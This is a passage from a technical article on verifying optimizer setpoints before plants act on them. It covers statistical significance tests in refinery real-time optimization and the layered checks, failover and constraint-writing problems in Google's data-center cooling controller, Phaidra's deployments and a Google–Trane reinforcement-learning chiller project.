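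Suppose the optimizer sets a heater's temperature and feed flow, with standard deviations of 1.2 °C and 0.4 tonnes an hour. If noise affects the two independently, T² is the sum of their squared changes, each measured in standard deviations. A change of 3 °C and 1 tonne an hour is 2.5 standard deviations in each, so T² is 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5 and the change passes. A change of 2.4 °C and 0.8 tonnes an hour is 2 standard deviations in each, so T² is 8, the change fails, and the setpoints stay as they are.

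The result can be quite different if noise usually pushes both setpoints in the same direction. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between them.

| Change in temperature and flow, in standard deviations | T², no correlation | T², correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| +2.5 and +2.5 | 12.5, passes | 6.9, held back |
| +2 and +2 | 8, held back | 4.4, held back |
| +2 and −2 | 8, held back | 40, passes |

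Because the noise in the two setpoints is correlated, it often raises both together, so a joint rise must be larger to pass the test. Noise rarely raises one setpoint while lowering the other, so a modest change of that kind is enough. Separate thresholds for each setpoint would miss this difference.

The test sets no upper limit on T². If a fault makes the optimizer calculate 400 °C for a heater at 165 °C, T² is very large and the setpoint passes. The plant therefore needs fixed limits as well as the test.

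It also depends on the optimizer's own model, which supplies the sensitivities in K. A plant that receives setpoints from the cloud may not have that model. It could instead estimate Q from the scatter of the setpoints it received while conditions were steady, provided the optimizer made enough calculations then.

### A simulated reactor

Cheng and Zafiriou tried the test on a simulated chemical reactor in which two raw materials, A and B, turn into two products. The optimizer chose two setpoints, the flow of B and the reactor temperature, starting from 1.0 kg per second and 85 °C. The simulation added 1.2% noise to the composition measurements. The optimizer's model had the wrong reaction rates, to imitate the mismatch between a real plant and its model.

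Without the test, the setpoints moved toward the true optimum over the first 22 periods, then kept wandering around it because the noise was now larger than any remaining error. With the test and its limit of 10.53, the setpoints still moved toward the optimum early on, and the test blocked the noise-driven moves after period 22. It wrongly blocked one change, at period 14, that would have corrected a small but real error. The optimizer corrected that error over the next periods.

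One false rejection in 22 periods is a good result, but it comes from a single simulated run. The financial benefit was small because the reactor's true profit hardly changed when the setpoints varied near the optimum. In this case, the main benefit was fewer unnecessary adjustments.

The T² calculation becomes less reliable when the best setpoint is at a limit. If the optimizer sets the heater to its upper limit of 180 °C, small amounts of noise don't change the setpoint, and the calculated scatter is zero. More noise might move the best setpoint below the limit, but the sensitivities in K don't account for this. Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, instead calculated the region where each optimum probably lies, taking the limits into account. Their method compares the new result's region with the previous one's and changes the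 setpoints only if the two overlap little enough.

They tested it on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated plant that researchers often use to compare optimizers. The simulation covered 100 runs, with a sudden 50% increase in one reaction-rate parameter halfway through. The total profit was $106,570 without a test and $106,670 with a moderately strict one. With a stricter setting, it fell to $106,370, below the total with no test, because the optimizer was too slow to follow real changes. All three totals are within 0.3%, so for this reactor, too, the test affected the number of adjustments more than the profit.

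### Trust regions and smaller moves

Industry had simpler ways to restrain an optimizer. Ronholm and Marlin's *Move Moderation in Real-Time Optimization Systems* describes the usual practice in the early 2000s, which combined two rules. The optimizer had to find its next answer within a trust region, a small range around the current setpoints, and the plant changed nothing if the profit increase was below a set minimum.

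A trust region resembles a rate limit, but the optimizer takes it into account during the calculation, so the resulting setpoints still fit together.

Together, the two rules can block a profitable change. Suppose the heater is at 165 °C and would earn $300 an hour more at 178 °C, but the first 2 °C would add only $10 an hour. If the trust region extends 2 °C in each direction and the minimum increase is $25 an hour, the optimizer never takes the first step. Ronholm and Marlin point out this weakness, and add that the best direction within a small region may be a poor one for the whole move.

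Trust regions can also seriously degrade the performance of the statistical test, as Zhang, Nadler and Forbes (2001) warned in *Results analysis for trust constrained real-time optimization*. In the heater example, if each run can change the temperature by at most 2 °C and the flow by at most 0.6 tonnes an hour, the largest possible T² is about 5 when noise affects the two independently. No change can then reach the limit of 10.53, however much the plant would gain from it.

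They solved this by testing the dual variables as well as the setpoints. A dual variable measures how much the predicted profit would rise if a limit were slightly looser. If its value at the edge of the trust region is clearly above zero despite the noise, there is good reason to keep moving the setpoints in that direction, even though each step is small.

The statistical test can also pass moves that are larger than they need to be. Profit often has a ridge, a line of operating points along which it barely changes. A small change in the data can move the calculated optimum a long way along the ridge for very little gain, and large moves disturb product quality while the plant settles. Ronholm and Marlin therefore added a step after the test, called move moderation, which chooses a point between the current setpoints and the new optimum. It minimizes

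θ × (size of the move)² + (profit given up)²

where engineers choose θ to set how much they dislike large moves. Suppose the full move of 13 °C would earn $300 an hour and a move of 8 °C would earn $290. With θ = 2, the full move scores 2 × 169 = 338. The shorter one scores 2 × 64 + 10² = 228, so the plant moves by 8 °C. The shortened move must still be large enough to pass the T² test, and engineers can cap the profit it gives up.

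In simulations of a modified Williams-Otto reactor, move moderation greatly reduced the number of large moves under every disturbance tried, including biased sensors, impure feed and sudden changes in reaction rate. Profit rose or fell very slightly.

The combination worked less well when some composition measurements were missing. The total number of moves fell, but the number of large moves rose. Ronholm and Marlin thought the T² test was probably blocking changes. Fewer measurements make the calculated setpoints less certain, so a change has to be larger to pass the test, and by then the plant may be far from the new setpoints. When they removed the test, large moves became much rarer and profit did not fall.

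### When the model is wrong

The most serious failure in Ronholm and Marlin's study came from a model with the wrong structure. The simulated plant had three chemical reactions, but the optimizer's model had only two. After a sudden change in reaction rate, profit stayed far below the best possible level. Profit improved greatly without the T² test, so the test had kept the plant at a poor operating point. Ronholm and Marlin advised removing the test in such cases or relaxing its limit.

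A likely reason is that an optimizer with a poor model improves the plant in small steps, refitting its parameters after each one. If each step is small compared with the noise, the test blocks it. The next run starts from the same setpoints and similar data and produces a similar step, which the test also blocks.

Cheng and Zafiriou's optimizer also had a wrong model, but it didn't get stuck. Its model had the right reaction with the wrong rates, which is a milder error than leaving a reaction out. The optimizer also corrected its search direction directly from the measured compositions, so it depended less on the model's predictions.

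A wrong model can also make the test accept a bad setpoint. Yip and Marlin divide an optimizer's errors into variability, the scatter that noise causes from one run to the next, and offset, the distance between the plant's true optimum and the answer the model would give without noise. Q contains only variability, so T² does not measure offset.

Suppose the heater is already at its best temperature, 165 °C, but a faulty model puts the optimum at about 178 °C in every run, with a scatter of 1.2 °C. The first proposed change is almost 11 standard deviations, which gives a T² of about 117, so it passes the test and the plant moves to 178 °C. The next few runs give 177.5 °C and 178.9 °C. The test correctly treats these differences as noise, and the plant stays at 178 °C. A thermometer that always reads 10 °C low can have the same effect. Averaging more readings makes the problem slightly worse,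 because it reduces the scatter and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The plant's response to a change is better evidence of offset. If the optimizer forecasts an extra $300 an hour from each of several changes and the plant earns nothing extra, the model is probably wrong. This comparison is possible only after a bad setpoint has taken effect, but it can prevent the next one.

Researchers have also tried to detect or correct model errors more directly. In *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, Miletic and Marlin developed a test for ill-conditioning, which occurs when the data cannot reliably determine the model's parameters. For example, a dirty heat exchanger and a weak pump might affect the available measurements in nearly the same way. The model can then fit the data well even when its values for both are badly wrong. The test prevents such estimates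 from reaching the optimizer.

Zyngier (2006), in *Monitoring, Diagnosing and Enhancing the Performance of Linear Closed-Loop Real-Time Optimization Systems*, proposed estimating how much money uncertain parameters could cost. This estimate, the "Profit Gap," is the difference between the highest and lowest profit the plant might earn under the optimizer, given the range of plausible parameter values. If the gap is large, the next step is to design an experiment on the plant to narrow the range. The method assumes that the model's structure is correct, so it would not have helped with the missing reaction.

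Another approach, modifier adaptation, uses plant measurements to estimate how the plant responds to small changes, then corrects the optimization. Del Rio Chanona, Graciano and Chachuat (2019), in *A Modifier Adaptation Approach to Real-Time Optimization Employing Machine Learning*, explain that it can reach the plant's true optimum even if the model's structure is wrong. Câmara and colleagues found methods of this kind virtually absent from industry in 2016, because the experiments needed to measure the plant's responses take too long and disrupt production.

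### Results from operating refineries

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, in which researchers know the true optimum. Câmara and colleagues instead examined records from two commercial RTO packages in use at two Brazilian refineries, which show how the earlier steps of the procedure worked in practice. Most of the records came from one package, which ran 1,000 times in three months. In 40.3% of those runs, the calculation that fits the model to the plant data failed to find a solution.

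One setting made the steady-state test largely ineffective. Users could enter a tolerance, and the software used it in place of s_d² whenever it was larger. In the earlier example of a heater climbing from 160 to 169 °C, a tolerance of 20 would raise R from 0.11 to about 2.2, and the heater would count as steady.

Câmara and colleagues compared the test's results with and without the users' tolerances for eight signals over 23 days. The original test classed each signal as steady between 0% and 6.8% of the time. With the tolerances, the range was 81.1% to 99.5%, and one flow went from 0% to 98.3%.

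Neither version of the test was much use as a check. The original was so sensitive that it found no steady periods, even where a flow looked level on a chart. Filters in the control system and frequent sampling had made each reading similar to the one before, which lowers R in the same way as a real drift. The optimizer would hardly ever have run without the tolerances, but with them it sometimes fitted a steady-state model to a plant that was still changing. Choosing between the two versions is harder in complex plants, which Galan and colleagues note may rarely stay steady for long.

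The fitted models were unstable too. The crude oil entering the unit changed about once a week, yet many of the eleven parameters describing it commonly differed by up to 20% between successive runs. The software kept each parameter within a plausible range, but this pushed the errors into other parts of the model. One of them was at the edge of its range in 92.1% of the successful runs.

The optimizer's median forecast of extra profit was 0.01%. A rule requiring an increase of at least 0.1% would have blocked more than half of the changes. When the next run started, the model's estimate of actual profit was usually lower than the previous run had forecast. The forecast and the estimate come from the same imperfect model, so they don't prove that the refinery lost money, but they suggest that many of the changes achieved nothing. Câmara and colleagues concluded that plants need a way to separate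 significant results from noise, and cited Miletic and Marlin's test among others.

However, that test might have let many of these changes through. If engineers calculate Q from sensor noise alone, they leave out the scatter caused by unsteady data and unreliable fitting. T² is then too large, and changes caused by these faults look significant. Engineers could get a more realistic Q by estimating the scatter from past results during uneventful periods. Ronholm and Marlin also expected engineers to tune the control limit from experience with the plant.

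Tuning and the rest of an RTO system require skilled staff. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues cite the need for highly qualified engineers as one reason relatively few plants had adopted RTO successfully. An older article, Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining*, counted about 100 large refinery applications of RTO worldwide, compared with 5,000 of advanced process control, the layer below RTO.

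Mathur's recent account in Control Global is more optimistic. It describes successful closed-loop systems that have paid for themselves in anywhere from less than a month to two years and are typically online at least 99% of the time. However, an optimizer can be online while it follows noise. In Mathur's outline of a run, the optimized values go to the controllers without any results analysis.

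## Google's data-center cooling and its two layers of verification

The cooling controller that Google announced in August 2018 sends new setpoints from the cloud every five minutes, much more often than a refinery optimizer does. Operators had applied the previous system's recommendations by hand, so the new controller needed automatic checks to replace their confirmation.

### Recommendations applied by hand

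A data center's computers give off a lot of heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tried to reduce the energy this takes. They trained neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site that uses 112 MWh in total, including 100 MWh for computing, has a PUE of 1.12. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could avoid recommendations likely to break an operating limit.

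In live tests, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. At the example site, that would lower the overhead from 12 MWh to 10.2 MWh.

Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that applying its advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Young (2018), in *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres*, quotes Google operator Dan Fuenffinger as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. With new setpoints every five minutes, one person would have to approve 144 sets in a 12-hour shift and might stop checking them closely.

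### One five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao outline the 2018 controller's cycle, and two Google patent documents add detail. The patents describe possible designs, which may differ from what Google runs at its sites.

Each cycle starts when the cloud software takes a snapshot of the cooling system's sensor readings. It then compares billions of possible actions. *Integrating Machine Learning Into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which each action is a complete set of settings, for example cooling-tower water at 68 °F (20 °C), a pump at 500 rpm and ten cooling units running. The software divides each continuous setting into steps. A valve position between 0 and 1 has 21 possible values in steps of 0.05, and seven such settings have about 1.8 billion combinations.

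For each candidate, the networks predict energy use and conditions such as water temperature over the next hour. The software discards candidates that are predicted to break a constraint and those whose predictions have low confidence. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to measure confidence. Several networks, each trained on a different sample of the plant's history, score the same candidate, and the spread of their scores indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

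Suppose five networks predict PUEs of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.18 for candidate A, and 1.09, 1.10, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11 for candidate B. A has the better average, 1.09 against 1.10, but a ranking that penalizes disagreement among the networks would put B first. Google's controller penalizes disagreement, though the patent also allows a ranking that favors it, so that the software can try unfamiliar settings and learn from the results.

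This filter is most useful in conditions the plant has rarely been in, where the networks' predictions are likely to differ. It offers little protection against a sensor that has always read 2 °C low, because all five networks learned from that sensor's readings and can make the same error.

Next, the software checks the best actions against safety constraints that the data-center operators defined. It sends the approved actions to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints and carries them out. Five minutes later, a new snapshot records the plant's response.

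### What the local controller can test

Google has not published the constraints in its local control systems, but Gao and colleagues describe several tests such a controller could run. It can reject settings outside a permitted range, such as a request to run an eleventh cooling tower at a site that allows only ten at once. It can also check that sensor readings are within acceptable ranges, and it switches to on-site rules if equipment fails or the optimizer's regular "heartbeat" signal stops.

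Another test measures the variance of recent setpoints, which can reveal an unstable optimizer. For example, the requested water temperature might alternate between 20 and 24 °C every five minutes. Both values are within range, and a rate limit of 5 °C per step allows each change, but over an hour the requests have a standard deviation of about 2 °C, far more than a stable optimizer would produce in steady weather. This test can miss a slow drift, as a rate limit can. If the request rises by 0.1 °C every five minutes, the standard deviation over an hour is less than 0.4 °C.

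When a set fails a test, the controller can hold the last known good settings and then switch to a rule-based fallback. The main claim of the granted patent, *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities*, includes the switch to default settings. The controller rejects the whole set even if only one value is bad, which avoids the untested combinations that clamping can create. But one overly strict limit can block several good setpoints along with the one it covers. If an operator then has to turn remote control back on, the plant can lose hours of savings from a false rejection instead of five minutes' worth.

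### Eight mechanisms, mostly for use after execution

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The table sorts them by when they act.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before execution | Removes low-confidence actions |
| Two-layer verification | Before execution | Tests actions in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Throughout | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
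| Continuous monitoring | After execution | Watches for broken safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | After execution | Puts the plant in a neutral state if the AI breaks a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | After execution | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | After execution | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Mostly after execution | Lets an operator overrule the AI at any time |

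When a bad setpoint arrives over a working connection, only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification can stop it before equipment acts on it. An operator could in principle step in before then, but the controller doesn't wait for approval. Most of the other mechanisms limit how long a bad setpoint stays in force. That can be enough if, for example, the servers take 20 minutes to overheat and monitoring detects the problem in five.

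The eight mechanisms are not all independent, because failover, smooth transfer and the fallback rules are parts of one response. That response starts only after monitoring detects a broken constraint or an operator intervenes. It might not start automatically if the monitoring uses a faulty temperature sensor, or if a setpoint wastes electricity without breaking a safety constraint.

### What the local layer adds

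The local check can catch errors that arise after the cloud check. If a transmission fault changes a setpoint from 20 °C to 200 °C, a range limit on site stops it, though the same limit would miss a change from 20 to 21 °C. The local check also works if a software update accidentally disables the cloud check, or if an intruder in the cloud system removes the constraints.

The local check also helps when the cloud's constraint list is out of date. Suppose a chiller is under repair, and the operators lower the maximum water temperature on site from 24 to 22 °C. If nobody updates the cloud's list, the optimizer may send 23 °C, which the local check rejects. The local controller may also have newer information about the equipment, since a pump can fail after the cloud software takes its snapshot.

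If both layers have the same limits, however, they miss the same bad setpoints. If each check misses 10% of bad setpoints, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when the limits are identical and everything else works. Different limits also block more good setpoints. If each check refuses 1% of good setpoints, together they refuse almost 2% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when they always refuse the same ones.

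Gamble and Gao call the local check redundant and write that the control system has its own constraints, but they don't explain how these differ from the cloud's. In the patents, the cloud software predicts the next hour, while the local controller checks the setpoints, their recent history and the plant's present state. A setpoint could therefore be within every local limit and still overheat the servers 40 minutes later. If the cloud's prediction were wrong, the local controller would have no prediction of its own to compare it with, and monitoring would have to detect the temperature rise as it happened.

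### A deliberately narrow operating range

Google limited the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant could handle, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao reported a 12% improvement at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. They measured this in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, a standard unit of heat removal. A plant that used 0.60 kW per ton would use 0.42 after a 30% improvement. Over the same nine months, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million.

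The measurements and baselines differ, so these figures don't show that direct control saved less than the 40% achieved by the 2016 recommendations. Google also published no comparison with a wider operating range, so the figures don't show how much potential saving was lost to the narrow one. Counting refused setpoints wouldn't reveal this loss either, because an optimizer constrained to the narrow range never proposes the good setpoints outside it.

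A cautious engineer might have ruled out some of the controller's best strategies, and limits set close to the operators' usual settings could have blocked them. Fuenffinger was impressed that the controller took advantage of winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao gives the example of reducing water flow in the cooling system, where conventional practice was to increase it. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, operators found the controller's changes counterintuitive, but on closer scrutiny the changes proved right for saving energy in those conditions.

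Narrow operation also limits what an optimizer can learn. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a separate Google controller for the fans and water valves on a server floor. They trained one model on a week of ordinary operation and another on three hours of deliberate random changes. The random changes followed the rule

u_next = max(u_min, min(u_max, u_now + v))

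where u is a fan speed or valve position and v is a random change no larger than a set maximum. With limits of 50% and 70% and a maximum change of 5 percentage points, a fan at 68% could move to anywhere between 63% and 70%.

The model trained on a week of ordinary operation produced a worse controller than the one trained on random changes, despite having 56 times as much data. At similar temperatures and pressures, power and water cost an average of 117.9 units with the first model and 110.2 with the second, though each ran for only about a day and under somewhat different conditions. Lazic and colleagues explain that the existing controllers had kept the plant in too narrow a range for a model to learn how it behaved elsewhere. The researchers built their own limits on range and rate of change into the optimizer, so these were not local checks, but they show that a plant can be run at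 new settings within firm bounds.

### No published record of refusals

Google has not published how many setpoints either layer rejected, how often the controller failed over, or whether a bad setpoint ever caused an incident. Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was operating safely and dependably, but gave no supporting data. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of the data from Google's work since 2016 remained unpublished.

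Without these figures, nobody outside Google can calculate the checks' miss rate or false rejection rate. A site receives about 105,000 sets of setpoints a year. Even a year without incidents would not be enough to calculate these rates, because the checks may have caught every bad set, the optimizer may have sent none, or the cooling system may have had enough spare capacity to absorb them. To separate these explanations, Google could send bad setpoints to the local check in a test and have engineers review the setpoints the check refuses in normal operation.

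### Google's system and Phaidra up to 2026

In 2018, Gao told Trellis that the controller was running in multiple Google data centers and that the company planned to extend it to more. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Google's tests of a related controller at two other sites with the equipment maker Trane.

How Google uses the data-center system today is less clear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported in January that the system makes recommendations for operators to review and implement, with more automation planned. This description matches the 2016 system but conflicts with the 2018 announcement. The magazine may have relied on old information, or Google may have brought back manual approval at some sites.

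Former members of the Google team founded Phaidra, which sells similar control software to other plants. The available information about its checks and results comes from the company. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a drug and vaccine site in West Point, Pennsylvania, with four connected chiller plants. As at Google, operators began by reviewing and applying the software's recommendations. In a month-long trial at one plant in 2021, they also told Phaidra why they had not applied some recommendations, and the company used this feedback to improve the software. Phaidra reports energy savings of 16.2% compared with the plant's existing control rules.

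Direct control of all four plants was ready in April 2022, and by the end of that year it had been running an average of 84% of the time. Operators could switch to local control whenever they needed to work on equipment, and Phaidra doesn't break the time down by cause, so the remaining 16% is not a rejection rate.

Savings under direct control were at first smaller than in the trial. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the four plants needed coordination because they all supplied the same chilled-water loop. Phaidra then added a fifth piece of software to balance the load between them. A separate local check in each building would probably have missed this problem, because each building's setpoints could be reasonable for that building and still waste energy across the site.

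Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes checks split between the plant's control system and the company's infrastructure. The control system monitors temperatures, pressures, equipment limits and the network connection, and gives operators an override. Phaidra's infrastructure checks that setpoints are within their allowed ranges and looks for delayed data, outliers and sensor drift. It also monitors the connection and its own response time. The plant returns to local control if a sensor drifts, the connection is lost, a cyberattack is detected or constraints are badly configured.

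Phaidra does not explain how it detects badly configured constraints, such as a maximum that looks plausible but is too high for the plant. The company acknowledges part of this problem by asking operators to report unwritten limits.

The range check in that account runs on Phaidra's side, so it would not protect the plant if Phaidra's software failed. Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024) describes an additional on-site check, in which the plant's existing control program validates the AI's setpoints before using them. The description comes from an operator's diary that is openly fictional, so it shows what the company intends and is not evidence from a real plant.

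Phaidra also begins with tighter limits than the equipment needs and loosens them as operators grow more comfortable. A few trouble-free months are weak evidence for loosening them, because they show only how the optimizer behaves inside the old limits. Loosening one limit at a time, in small steps, would let operators see how the plant responds before they go further.

Phaidra has since moved further into data centers. In March 2026, it announced work with CoreWeave and Applied Digital on controlling liquid cooling for AI computers. In September, it announced that Aligned Data Centers was deploying Phaidra Prism, which gives operators analysis to help them run and troubleshoot their sites.

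## Two commercial buildings cooled by a learned controller

Google's related project with Trane produced a much more detailed account of how engineers wrote an optimizer's limits and what went wrong. In the project's 2022 paper, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe an optimizer based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recorded results which actions work best. The optimizer controlled two chiller plants, one cooling several buildings on a university campus and the other cooling a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

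Every five minutes, the optimizer chose 12 values, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the number of pumps to run. This was harder than in a data center because the optimizer had to coordinate several chillers and the cooling load changed as people came and went.

### Tests on alternating days

Each test lasted three months. The optimizer ran the plant one day and the plant's existing control rules ran it the next, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every changeover, when the plant was still responding to the previous day's controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

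The optimizer used about 9% less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) attributes the 9% saving to the university and the 13% saving to the mixed-use building.

Engineers had tuned the existing rules before the tests, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. But the optimizer saved least in hot weather with heavy loads, when the equipment was close to full capacity and there were fewer choices to make. The tests took place mostly between seasons, so a full summer might have lowered the average savings.

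### A filter in the optimizer and checks in the building

The optimizer considered up to 100,000 candidate actions (sets of the 12 values) in each cycle. A filter removed the candidates that broke a constraint, and the optimizer chose from the rest. The filter was part of the optimizer, so it was not a local check.

The BMS ran the local checks. It tested whether each incoming action was safe and could change the action before passing it to the equipment. This arrangement resembles the two layers in the 2018 data-center system. Luo and colleagues describe the filter in detail but don't list the BMS's checks or report how often they changed an action. The savings of 9% and 13% include the effect of any setpoints the BMS changed, but without those details readers can't calculate how much the changes reduced the savings.

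Most of the evidence from the two sites is about the filter's limits, but it is still useful for local checks because the people who write a plant's local limits face the same difficulties.

### 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements

The optimizer had 59 constraints on its actions. At one site, for example, each chiller's setpoint had to be between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), and the plant had to run between one and three cooling towers. The optimizer can check these values before sending them, so its recommendations can be guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, but this guarantee does not extend to the values that reach the plant.

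Another 24 constraints applied to later measurements. One might require the supply-water temperature to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) for the next 15 minutes. The optimizer can't guarantee this, because a sudden rise in cooling load could push the temperature to 46 °F even if the optimizer had requested 44 °F water. It can only predict the measurement and avoid actions that seem likely to break the limit.

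The plants could tolerate small violations of the measurement constraints. An optimizer can assign a penalty to each violation and weigh it against the energy saved, but the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalties from plant managers. A manager may know that 46 °F is worse than 45 °F without knowing how many kilowatt-hours the difference is worth. The researchers instead designed the filter to meet every measurement constraint if its predictions were correct.

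A local check can enforce an action constraint using the setpoint alone. For a measurement constraint, either the check needs its own prediction, which could come from simulating the plant, or the plant must respond once the measurement nears the limit. Responding works well when equipment acts quickly. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, describes a Californian house where an optimizer planned electricity use a day ahead, including car charging and air conditioning. A separate rule-based controller ran many times faster, monitoring the current and reducing flexible loads before they could overload the electrical panel. Water temperature responds much more slowly, so by the time a chiller plant detects a problem, it may be too late to prevent a violation.

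Some limits also change with conditions. One constraint in the Trane project had this form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂) / (h₂ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values the facility manager chooses. The formula could describe a water-temperature limit that falls as the weather warms. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants a base value of 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside (l₁ and l₂) and 44 °F when it is 80 °F outside (h₁ and h₂). The formula draws a straight line between those points, adds a 3 °F allowance and caps the limit at h₃, here 52 °F. The water limit is 52 °F on a 55 °F day, 50 °F on a 70 °F day and 47 °F on an 85 °F day.

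A limit like this adapts to the weather, but if the outdoor sensor read too low, the limit would be too loose on days when the building needs colder water.

### The margin for uncertainty

To predict the measurements, the optimizer used ten neural networks, which learned from the same data in different orders and from different starting points. For each candidate action, it calculated the average of their predictions, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which shows how much the networks disagreed. With an upper limit u, it kept the candidate only if

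μ + ασ ≤ u

The researchers set α to 1, so the average prediction had to be at least one standard deviation below the limit. The table applies the rule to three invented candidates and a limit of 45 °F.

| Candidate | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 °F | 0.3 °F | 44.5 °F | Kept |
| B | 44.7 °F | 0.2 °F | 44.9 °F | Kept |
| C | 44.2 °F | 1.1 °F | 45.3 °F | Removed |

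A and C have the same average prediction, but the networks' predictions are more spread out for C, perhaps because the plant has rarely run that way. By removing C, the filter prevents a violation if the water would have reached 46 °F, but it loses a good action if the water would have stayed at 44.2 °F.

Raising α makes the filter more cautious. If prediction errors follow a bell curve and σ measures them correctly, a candidate that only just passes the filter has about a 16% chance of breaking the limit when α is 1, and about 2% when α is 2. But with α at 2, the filter would also remove B.

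In about 5% of cycles, the optimizer tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from it. It chose these actions from the candidates that had passed the filter, so they were subject to the same constraints.

The margin doesn't help when all ten networks make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found a serious mistake like this in early versions. The existing rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict most of the past data from the weather and cooling load without using the setpoints. Such a network predicts the same water temperature for every candidate, so the filter keeps or removes them all. σ can still be small because the networks agree.

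The model's predictions matched past data well, so ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem. The researchers tested whether the model responded sensibly to changes. In one test, they took a recorded situation with a chiller setpoint of 42 °F, moved the setpoint 0.5 °F up or down, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. They built up a few dozen such tests and relied mainly on the average error to decide whether to put a new model into service.

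They also trained the model only on data from days when the optimizer was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the existing rules. This fits the result on Google's server floor, where varied settings also made better training data.

The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for deciding whether to turn off a chiller. To protect the chillers, a constraint prevented them from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so the optimizer would have needed to predict whether the remaining chillers could handle the load for the next two hours. The researchers used handwritten rules for this decision and the model for the rest.

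### Conflicting, overly tight and mistaken limits

The facility managers could easily recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every constraint in advance in a form that software could use. They wrote such a list with Trane and the researchers before the tests, and the optimizer's behavior then exposed several kinds of error in it.

Some constraints conflicted, so in certain cycles the filter removed every candidate and the researchers had to work out which constraints were incompatible. For example, one rule might require at least two pumps when two chillers are running, while another allows only one pump when the flow is below 1,500 gallons per minute. With two chillers running and a flow of 1,400 gallons per minute, no number of pumps would satisfy both rules. Engineers could find many such conflicts before a test by checking whether each past plant condition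 leaves at least one permitted action.

Other limits were too tight. The optimizer met the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did, but both violated some of them. Violating those limits was poor evidence of a bad setpoint, since the plant had already been violating them under the existing rules. The researchers and Trane corrected the limits. Checking a proposed limit against a few months of past data would show how often the plant already violates it.

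The constraints also blocked good actions. The researchers regularly compared the optimizer's decisions with those of the existing rules. Several times, they found that the rules had triggered an action that the optimizer would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

This comparison is a practical way to find false rejections, but it misses those that affect only setpoints the existing rules never chose. The optimizer saved energy partly by making the cooling-tower water colder than the rules did. If a limit had blocked that strategy, checking the limit against the rules' past decisions would not have revealed the problem.

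Faulty data could make a correct limit useless. At the first site, some sensors reported in different units from those used in the constraints. If a maximum of 45 is meant in °F but the sensor reports in °C, water at 12 °C (54 °F) passes the check even though it is too warm. The team also found stuck sensors, sudden jumps and physically implausible readings. They made a checklist of these problems, which made the second site much quicker to prepare.

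### Ejecting the optimizer and letting it back in

The existing rules controlled each plant by default. The optimizer could send recommendations, but they had no effect until a BMS operator turned on a switch that enabled AI control.

AI control ended automatically if a constraint was violated by more than the tolerated amount, or if the optimizer failed to produce any action because of a software bug or conflicting constraints. The researchers and the BMS provider could also disable the optimizer at any time if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch back on before the optimizer could resume.

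This works like the "no return" option in a fieldbus controller, so the plant loses savings until someone acts. Ejections also helped the team find some data faults, which it discovered only after the plant had ejected the optimizer.

Overly tight limits are especially harmful with this arrangement. On a very hot day, the supply water might exceed its temperature limit even with every chiller at full capacity. Ejecting the optimizer and returning to the existing rules wouldn't lower the temperature, because the same chillers would have to remove the same heat. Luo and colleagues don't report the number of ejections, which would help show how often this happened.

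### Two sensors that disagreed by 2 °F

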